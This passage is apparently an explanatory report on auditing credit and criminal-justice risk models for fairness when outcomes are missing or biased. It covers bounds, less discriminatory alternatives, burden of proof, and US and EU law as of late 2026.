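### Filling in the case that is hardest to improve on

The auditor assumes that the current model is right about everyone whose outcome is missing, so those it flagged would have defaulted and those it didn't flag would have repaid. Any alternative that changes the prediction for one of these people then makes an error that the current model avoids. If an alternative still makes fewer errors overall, it must make fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

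Suppose the model flags 100 people with the same recorded characteristics. Of these, 60 are seen to repay, 10 are seen to default and 30 are unseen. If k of the unseen people would default, flagging everyone produces 60 + (30 − k) errors, and flagging no one produces 10 + k. Removing the flag therefore cuts the number of errors by

(90 − k) − (10 + k) = 80 − 2k.

The number of errors falls by 80 if all 30 would repay and by 20 if all 30 would default, which is the smallest possible reduction.

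Changing the model's prediction for a cell is certain to reduce errors if the people it is known to get wrong outnumber those it is known to get right plus those whose outcomes are unseen. Here, the 60 known errors outnumber the 10 known correct predictions and 30 unseen outcomes combined.

An alternative must also reduce errors in each group without widening the gap between the groups' flagging rates. Suppose these 100 people are the invented lender's applicants who have held the same job for five years. The lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, and its model flags 310 in group A and 450 in group B.

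| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen to repay | 20 | 40 |
| Seen to default | 3 | 7 |
| Unseen | 7 | 23 |
| Reduction in errors | 10 to 24 | 10 to 56 |
| Share of group flagged before | 31% | 45% |
| Share of group flagged after | 28% | 38% |

Removing the flag from these applicants lowers the error rate by at least 1 percentage point in each group and narrows the gap in flagging rates from 14 points to 10. The new model is therefore a less discriminatory alternative, regardless of how the unseen applicants would have behaved.

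A change that works for the 100 people together can fail for one group. If group B's 70 people included 33 seen to repay, 7 seen to default and 30 unseen, removing the flag could raise that group's error count by as many as 4. The change can also widen the gap in flagging rates. If 70 of the 100 people belonged to group A and 30 to group B, the rates would become 24% for A and 42% for B, an 18-point gap. The auditor would then have to combine the change with others.

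When applicants have many characteristics, the auditor needs a systematic way to find the best combination of decisions. After filling in the missing outcomes, the auditor weights each group's error rate, adds a penalty for unequal flagging, and chooses whichever decision gives the lower total for each kind of applicant. Liu and colleagues show how to find the right weights and penalty by minimizing a convex function of two numbers. The resulting model guarantees the largest possible accuracy gain for both groups without widening the flagging gap, and it does not use group membership as an input.

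They also prove that if no model beats the current one in this hardest case, the current model is on the frontier for at least one way the missing outcomes could have turned out. One then cannot tell from the records whether a better alternative exists. The proof requires some conditions on the data. For example, every kind of applicant must include people from both groups, as well as some people recorded as having defaulted and some recorded as having repaid.

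Liu and colleagues count a model as an alternative if it is more accurate for both groups and leaves the flagging gap unchanged. A judge might not call such a model less discriminatory, so an auditor should also report how much the gap narrows.

### Why the answer can be firm when the gap is not

The auditor still cannot tell which group the lender's model is more accurate for. The table shows the worst-case bounds before and after the change.

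| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | [0.656, 0.856] | [0.400, 0.900] | [−0.244, 0.456] |
| Alternative | [0.673, 0.873] | [0.433, 0.933] | [−0.260, 0.440] |

The alternative model is certainly more accurate for both groups, even though the two models' ranges overlap almost entirely. The ranges are wide because 700 applicants' outcomes are unseen, but the models disagree about only 30 of these applicants. They make the same predictions for the other 670, who therefore cancel out of the comparison. The performance gap between groups compares different people, so their unseen outcomes don't cancel this way.

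The worst case also differs from the one for the accuracy gap, which combines opposite extremes in the two groups. Here, a single set of outcomes makes the current model hardest to beat in both groups, so an alternative that passes the test with those outcomes passes it with any others. The flagging rates do not depend on the missing outcomes.

More detailed records can help here, although they could not narrow the worst-case bounds on accuracy. If the auditor knew only which applicants the model flags, they could only remove all the flags or a random share of them. Removing all the flags in group A would correct 112 known errors but create 48 known errors and possibly 150 more among unseen applicants. Job history makes an improvement certain because it picks out flagged applicants whom the lender mostly funded and who mostly repaid.

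To be certain of an improvement, the auditor needs at least one such cell in each group, with outcomes recorded for more than half of the people in it. The method is therefore most useful when a new model is stricter than the officers who made the past decisions. If the model flags the same people the officers refused, few of them will have recorded outcomes, so the auditor can rarely prove that removing their flags would help.

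The alternative looks better under the no-hidden-difference assumption. In this example, the estimated accuracy gains are 2.2 points in group A and 4.9 in group B, compared with a guaranteed 1 point in each without the assumption. The conclusion that both groups gain therefore does not depend on it.

### Testing for an alternative in a sample

The counts above describe a large population. In a sample, an auditor who searches thousands of kinds of applicants will find some kinds that repaid unusually often by chance, and an alternative model built around them may do no better on new applicants.

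Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* for data in which every outcome is seen. The auditor uses one part of the data to find a promising alternative and the rest to test whether it is more accurate for each group and fairer. Because the result depends on the split, they recommend repeating the process with different splits and taking the median p-value. The auditor concludes that an improvement exists only if this median is below half the usual threshold, such as 0.025 for a 5% test. Repetition also makes it harder for the auditor to report only a favorable split.

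When applied to an algorithm that a hospital used to enroll patients in a care program, the test rejected the hypothesis that no algorithm could improve both accuracy and fairness. The analysis also found that large gains in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues build a different test on Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which also assumes that every outcome is seen. The auditor estimates which combinations of error rates and flagging gap any model could achieve, then checks whether any of them improve on the current model. The natural test statistic has no random variation in large samples when the current model is on the frontier, so the usual way of setting a threshold fails. To restore some variation, the auditor tosses a coin for each person to decide which of the two estimates gives that person a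 weight of 0.5 and which gives 1.5. The auditor then sets the threshold with a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the sample at random.

The new version handles missing outcomes by reweighting the cases whose outcomes are seen and adding a correction like the one in the doubly robust method, so it again relies on the no-hidden-difference assumption. In the October 2026 draft, a test without that assumption is still in progress.

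An auditor can complete the dataset by filling in each missing outcome with the current model's prediction, then run the sample-splitting test of Auerbach and colleagues on it. Neither paper proposes this combination, but a significant result would be evidence that an improvement exists, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Cen and colleagues offer a less expensive way to search for a fairer model when the contested model is very large. They derive a formula for the tradeoff between loss and unequal flagging. A claimant can fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to larger ones. So far they have tested it only on synthetic data, and it does not handle missing outcomes.

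### Limits of the accuracy and fairness measures

Accuracy treats a missed default and a wrongly flagged borrower as equally bad, so it can favor absurd alternative models when defaults are uncommon. Under the no-hidden-difference assumption, a model that flagged nobody would be more accurate than the invented lender's model by 12 percentage points in group A and 22.5 points in group B, and it would have no gap in flagging rates. But it would be useless to a lender that wants to avoid bad loans.

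The alternative in the worked example has the same weakness. In group B, it removes the flag from 40 applicants who are known to repay, but also from 7 who are known to default and 23 who might. If a missed default costs the lender more than 40/30 (about 1.33) times as much as a wrongly flagged borrower, the improvement is no longer certain. Lenders often lose far more on a default than they earn on a good loan, so they could reasonably reject this alternative. Liu and colleagues are exploring other ways to measure loss.

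The choice of fairness measure matters just as much. If the auditor wanted similar true positive rates instead of similar flagging rates, the fairness comparison would also depend on the missing outcomes. The outcomes that make the current model hardest to beat on accuracy might not make it hardest to beat on fairness, so checking only that case would no longer be enough.

A formal definition also does not specify how much effort a lender should put into the search or what costs it should accept. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition can be adequate and that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness.

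It is also unclear how often real records would support a firm answer, because the October 2026 draft contains no empirical application. Liu and colleagues are still developing the applications and the software.

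## What an interval says about discrimination

An auditor who has computed a range for a performance gap still has to decide what the range means for the model and the people it scores. The table shows four kinds of result. The narrow range comes from a second invented lender with few missing outcomes, and the other examples come from the first.

| Result | Example | What the auditor can conclude |
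|---|---|---|
| The range excludes zero | False positive rate, multiples from 1 to 2: [−0.192, −0.077] | If the limits hold, the model wrongly flags a larger share of group B's repayers, by at least 7.7 points |
| A wide range contains zero | True positive rate, no assumption: [−0.568, 0.736] | The records do not show which group has the higher rate, or whether the two rates are close |
| A narrow range contains zero | True positive rate, second lender: [−0.010, 0.015] | The gap is at most 1.5 points in either direction |
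| The sign depends on Γ | True positive rate: −0.037 at Γ = 1, with zero in the range from Γ = 1.27 | Group B has the higher rate if unfunded applicants are at least as risky as similar funded ones, but less than 1.27 times as risky |

When a range contains zero, the records are consistent with equal performance across groups. But if the range is [−0.568, 0.736], they are equally consistent with gaps of −0.5 and 0.7. If a regulator passed every model whose range contained zero, lenders with the fewest recorded outcomes would pass most easily, and a lender that had never funded anyone would always pass because its range would run from −1 to 1.

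To conclude that two groups get equal performance, the auditor needs a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. The whole range, including its confidence interval, must lie inside that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the second lender's model passes if the sample is large enough. Drug regulators use similar reasoning when a company claims its generic drug works as well as the original.

The auditor should state the margin before seeing the result. Otherwise, someone who finds a range of [−0.03, 0.04] can choose a 5-point margin afterward to fit it. One way to set the margin is to count the people affected. If 900 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, a 5-point gap in false positive rates means 45 more people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants.

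Equality is hard to establish when many outcomes are missing. Without assumptions, the range for the accuracy gap can fit within a margin of 5 points either way only if the shares of unseen outcomes in the two groups add up to 10% or less. For the first lender, they add up to 70%. Even with multiples limited to between 1 and 2, this lender's range for the true positive rate gap is [−0.138, 0.080], which fits only within a margin of about 14 points or more.

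A range that excludes zero also has to be compared with a margin for how large a gap matters. If the gap is certain to be between 0.2 and 1.2 points, the model performs differently for the two groups, but the difference may be too small to matter.

### What counts as discrimination

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out the main meanings of discrimination in economics and American law. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which someone gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which someone uses group membership to predict better. Car insurers practice statistical discrimination when they charge men more because men have more accidents. The US Constitution forbids government agents to act with a "discriminatory purpose". Disparate impact law, which comes from statutes and covers only certain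 fields, does not require intent. A practice can violate it by harming a protected group without adequate justification.

The Supreme Court established that doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

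A performance gap cannot establish anyone's motive. It is more useful for measuring discrimination if discrimination means treating equally risky people differently, but "equally risky" has two meanings. Under the first, two applicants are equally risky if both would in fact repay. Gaps in a decision rule's true and false positive rates then measure discrimination directly. If a lender refuses everyone the model flags, the gap in false positive rates is the difference between groups in how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid. Arnold and colleagues used this meaning in their New York bail estimates, and Rambachan and colleagues also link gaps in these two rates to "group-level discrimination".

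"Equally risky" can instead mean that two applicants have the same probability of default, given what the lender knows. Under this definition, error rates can differ between groups even if the lender treats equally risky people alike.

Gaps in mean squared error do not measure discrimination under either meaning. If the invented lender raised the score of every flagged applicant in group B from 0.30 to 0.60, the mean squared error among those who were funded would rise from 0.19 to 0.31, but the model would still flag the same people.

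Calibration is also a poor measure of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighborhood. Suppose 20% of applicants in one neighborhood default, regardless of group, and a bank gives every applicant there a score of 0.20 and refuses them all. Half of these applicants have incomes and credit histories that put their risk at 5%. The scores are calibrated for every group, but the bank refuses people with a 5% risk in this neighborhood and accepts people with the same risk elsewhere. If most minority applicants live in this neighborhood, they bear most of the harm.

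A calibration gap can still be a warning. If people with a score of 0.30 default at 30% in one group and 20% in the other, a lender that uses a single cutoff holds the second group to a stricter standard. But we can't tell from the size of the gap how many people the lender treats differently as a result.

### One threshold, different error rates

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact probability of default and flags everyone whose risk is 25% or more. Groups P and Q each have 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would default.

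| Group | Risk | Applicants | Would default | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 500 | 50 | No |
| P | 30% | 500 | 150 | Yes |
| Q | 15% | 800 | 120 | No |
| Q | 40% | 200 | 80 | Yes |

The true positive rate is 150/200 = 0.75 in group P and 80/200 = 0.40 in group Q. The false positive rates are 350/800 = 0.44 and 120/800 = 0.15. The groups have the same average risk and face the same threshold, so the gaps come entirely from how risk is spread within each group. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

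Removing the gap in true positive rates can create a gap in false positive rates. To raise group Q's true positive rate to 0.75, the lender would have to flag about 467 of the applicants with a 15% risk. Group Q's false positive rate would then be 0.65, well above group P's.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the original rule does not discriminate because it treats people with similar risks alike, which they say accords with accepted legal standards. They regard different error rates as an expected result of predicting risk accurately. Under the definition that Arnold and colleagues use, the rule discriminates even though it applies one cutoff to both groups, because an applicant who would repay has a 44% chance of being flagged in group P and a 15% chance in group Q. Disparate impact law leaves room for both views because it treats whether a disparity exists and whether it is justified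 as separate questions.

One weakness in the defense of a common threshold is that the spread of risk depends partly on what the lender knows. Suppose rent records would show that, of the 500 applicants in group P with a 30% risk, 300 really have a 10% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. With the same threshold, the lender would flag only those 200, and group P's false positive rate would fall from 0.44 to 0.10. A lender that collects less information about one group can therefore treat that group's creditworthy members worse without changing the threshold. Blattner and Nelson found that thin credit files account for much of the accuracy gap in mortgage scoring, which suggests that this is a real concern. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that designers may leave out important predictors through inexperience. A common threshold is a good defense only if the lender has made reasonable use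 of the information available about both groups.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a model's decisions depart from those of a single threshold on true risk. In the example above, the original rule matches those decisions exactly, while the adjusted rule changes the decision for 467 of 2,000 people. But the measure requires each person's true risk, which may be unknown when outcomes are missing. The default rate for the 100 applicants who shared a file could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, so the auditor could not tell whether a 25% threshold should flag them.

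### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

All the bounds so far treat a recorded outcome as correct. In criminal justice, the record usually shows whether police arrested someone, but the public cares whether that person committed a crime. The bounds therefore cover the gap in how well the model predicts arrests, which may differ from the gap for crimes if police catch offenders more often in one group than in another.

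Suppose a court releases everyone, so no outcomes are missing. In each of two groups, 300 of 1,000 people offend. The model flags 200 of the offenders and 200 of the 700 others, so the true false positive rate is 0.286 in both groups. Police arrest 90% of offenders in the first group and 60% in the second, whether or not the model flagged them. The false positive rates computed from arrest records are 220/730 = 0.301 and 280/820 = 0.341, because each flagged offender who is not arrested is counted as a false positive. These rates differ by 4 percentage points even though the true rates are equal, and no choice of Γ would have revealed the error.

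Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate how much such errors could matter. They assume that everyone police arrest did offend, but that some offenders have no arrest on record. Let N be the number of people with no arrest, F the number of those whom the model flagged, and h the number who secretly offended. If h is no larger than F or N − F, the true false positive rate lies between

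(F − h) / (N − h) and F / (N − h).

A group's rate is lowest if the model flagged all the hidden offenders and highest if it flagged none of them. In the example, the number of hidden offenders, h, is 30 in the first group and 120 in the second, so the rates lie in [0.271, 0.314] and [0.229, 0.400]. The range for the gap now includes zero, but the auditor has to guess h because the court's records don't include it.

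Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated and predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. To simplify the reanalysis, Fogliato and colleagues treated the records of Black defendants as correct and varied the assumed share of white defendants who had reoffended without being caught.

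The area under the ROC curve for white defendants was about 0.69 in the records. If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% were, from 0.51 to 0.84. The finding of calibration could also fail if 4% were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores. In one version of the test, 20 such people with the same score were enough to overturn it.

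At the 12% figure, white defendants' true reoffending rate would equal the recorded rate for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap in error rates would then be larger than the recorded one for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders. Some people had argued instead that the gap was a byproduct of different rearrest rates and might vanish if those rates were equal.

Biased records can also create a calibration gap. The researchers built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that, at a given score, police had rearrested white offenders less often than Black offenders, so the model seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. But the whole gap could be due to 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) who had escaped arrest. In that case, adjusting the model to fit the arrest records might give white offenders scores that were too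 low.

These wide ranges come from extreme cases, in which the hidden reoffenders are the people with the highest or lowest scores. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the COMPAS error-rate bounds, then assumed that, within a group, an offender's chance of arrest is unrelated to the model's prediction. The arrested offenders are then a random sample of all offenders, so the recorded true positive rate is correct. But police may watch people with long criminal records more closely, and a model is likely to flag the same people. The assumption would then be false and the precise answer misleading. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions, so the auditor can see which ones produce the result.

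Missing and biased outcomes often occur together. Of the 14 fairness datasets that Fawkes and colleagues studied, about 60% had both problems and also had outcomes affected by a firm's own policies, such as an interest rate that makes default more likely. In a dataset of adults' incomes, they tested a model trained to have similar error rates in two groups. When they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing, the upper bound on the gap reached the largest value the measure can take. That is a worst case, but it means a narrow range that accounts only for missing outcomes gives little reassurance if the recorded outcomes are doubtful.

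### Who chooses Γ

In a dispute over a gap that appears at Γ = 1, the audited firm benefits from a large Γ, which can widen the range to include zero, and a critic benefits from a small one. The invented lender could cast doubt on the gap in true positive rates by arguing for a Γ of only 1.27, but would need 2.89 for the gap in false positive rates. If the firm instead wants to prove equality, it needs a narrow range, so it benefits from a small Γ and the critic from a large one.

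Reporting the breakdown value avoids choosing a single Γ, but the two sides can still disagree about whether 1.27 is large. A regulator could make it harder for either side to pick limits that suit it by fixing the limits for each group before anyone sees the results and requiring evidence for them, such as a survey of applicants who borrowed elsewhere or a small lottery.

### Who has to prove what

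If a range includes zero, the outcome of a dispute may depend on who bears the burden of proof. One argument for placing it on the critic is that people who accuse a firm of breaking the law normally have to prove it. Another is that lenders that refuse many applicants could almost never prove equality without assumptions, so placing the burden on lenders would condemn fair and unfair ones alike.

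The argument for putting the burden on the firm is that its decisions are why many of the outcomes are missing. The firm also holds the files, knows what its staff considered, and can pay for a lottery. If critics always bore the burden, a lender could protect itself from claims about error rates by refusing nearly everyone in a group.

A reasonable compromise would divide the burden of proof. The critic would have to show a gap that persists up to a Γ fixed in advance, and the firm could then rebut it with evidence that hidden differences are larger than that Γ allows. The firm would thus have to explain its own past decisions.

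US employment law already divides the burden of proof between claimant and employer, though it was not designed for missing outcomes. The claimant first shows that a hiring or promotion practice has a disparate impact. If the claim concerns the share of each group that the employer selects, no outcomes are missing. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", as the statute quoted by Liu and colleagues puts it. That can require evidence about job performance, which the employer has only for people it hired, so missing outcomes weaken the employer's case. At the last stage, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, so missing outcomes weaken the claimant's case instead. The test for a fairer model can sometimes establish whether such an alternative exists despite the missing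 outcomes.

### Whether the statistics capture the harm

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Narayanan suggests that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be debatable whether a court should jail people for crimes they might commit, and whether defendants can challenge a score they do not understand.

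How people use a model also matters. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The research that Narayanan cites attributes this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who became more lenient in setting bail than judges in more racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the risk scores alone would have missed this difference between judges.

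Equal error rates also don't show that a hiring tool works. A tool that rejected applicants at random would have no gap in true or false positive rates, but it would be useless to the employer and insulting to the applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised a candidate's score on one video interview tool.

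This argument is strong against treating a small gap as proof that a system is fair, but weaker against measuring gaps at all, which Narayanan doesn't oppose. Narayanan and co-authors hold that error rates can help to diagnose a discriminatory system but should not be constraints on a model. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny with several improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. The validity audits that Narayanan wants would also have missing outcomes, since an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so bounds would be useful there too.

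### The law in late 2026

The US federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact law. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended such enforcement by August 2026.

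An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The employment provisions Congress enacted in 1991 remain in force, and workers can still sue under them. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader disparate impact laws.

Lending law has changed more. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" that recognized disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.

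Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, but under the new rule a gap in error rates is not enough to establish a violation. The courts may still disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls theirs the second suit against the rule.

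The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have technical documentation, logging and an appropriate level of accuracy. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the US provisions described here specifies how a firm should handle outcomes it never observed. Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to identify relevant gaps in their data and how to address them. Those gaps could include missing outcomes, but the article does not require bounds or any other particular method, so a provider might report accuracy only for past borrowers.
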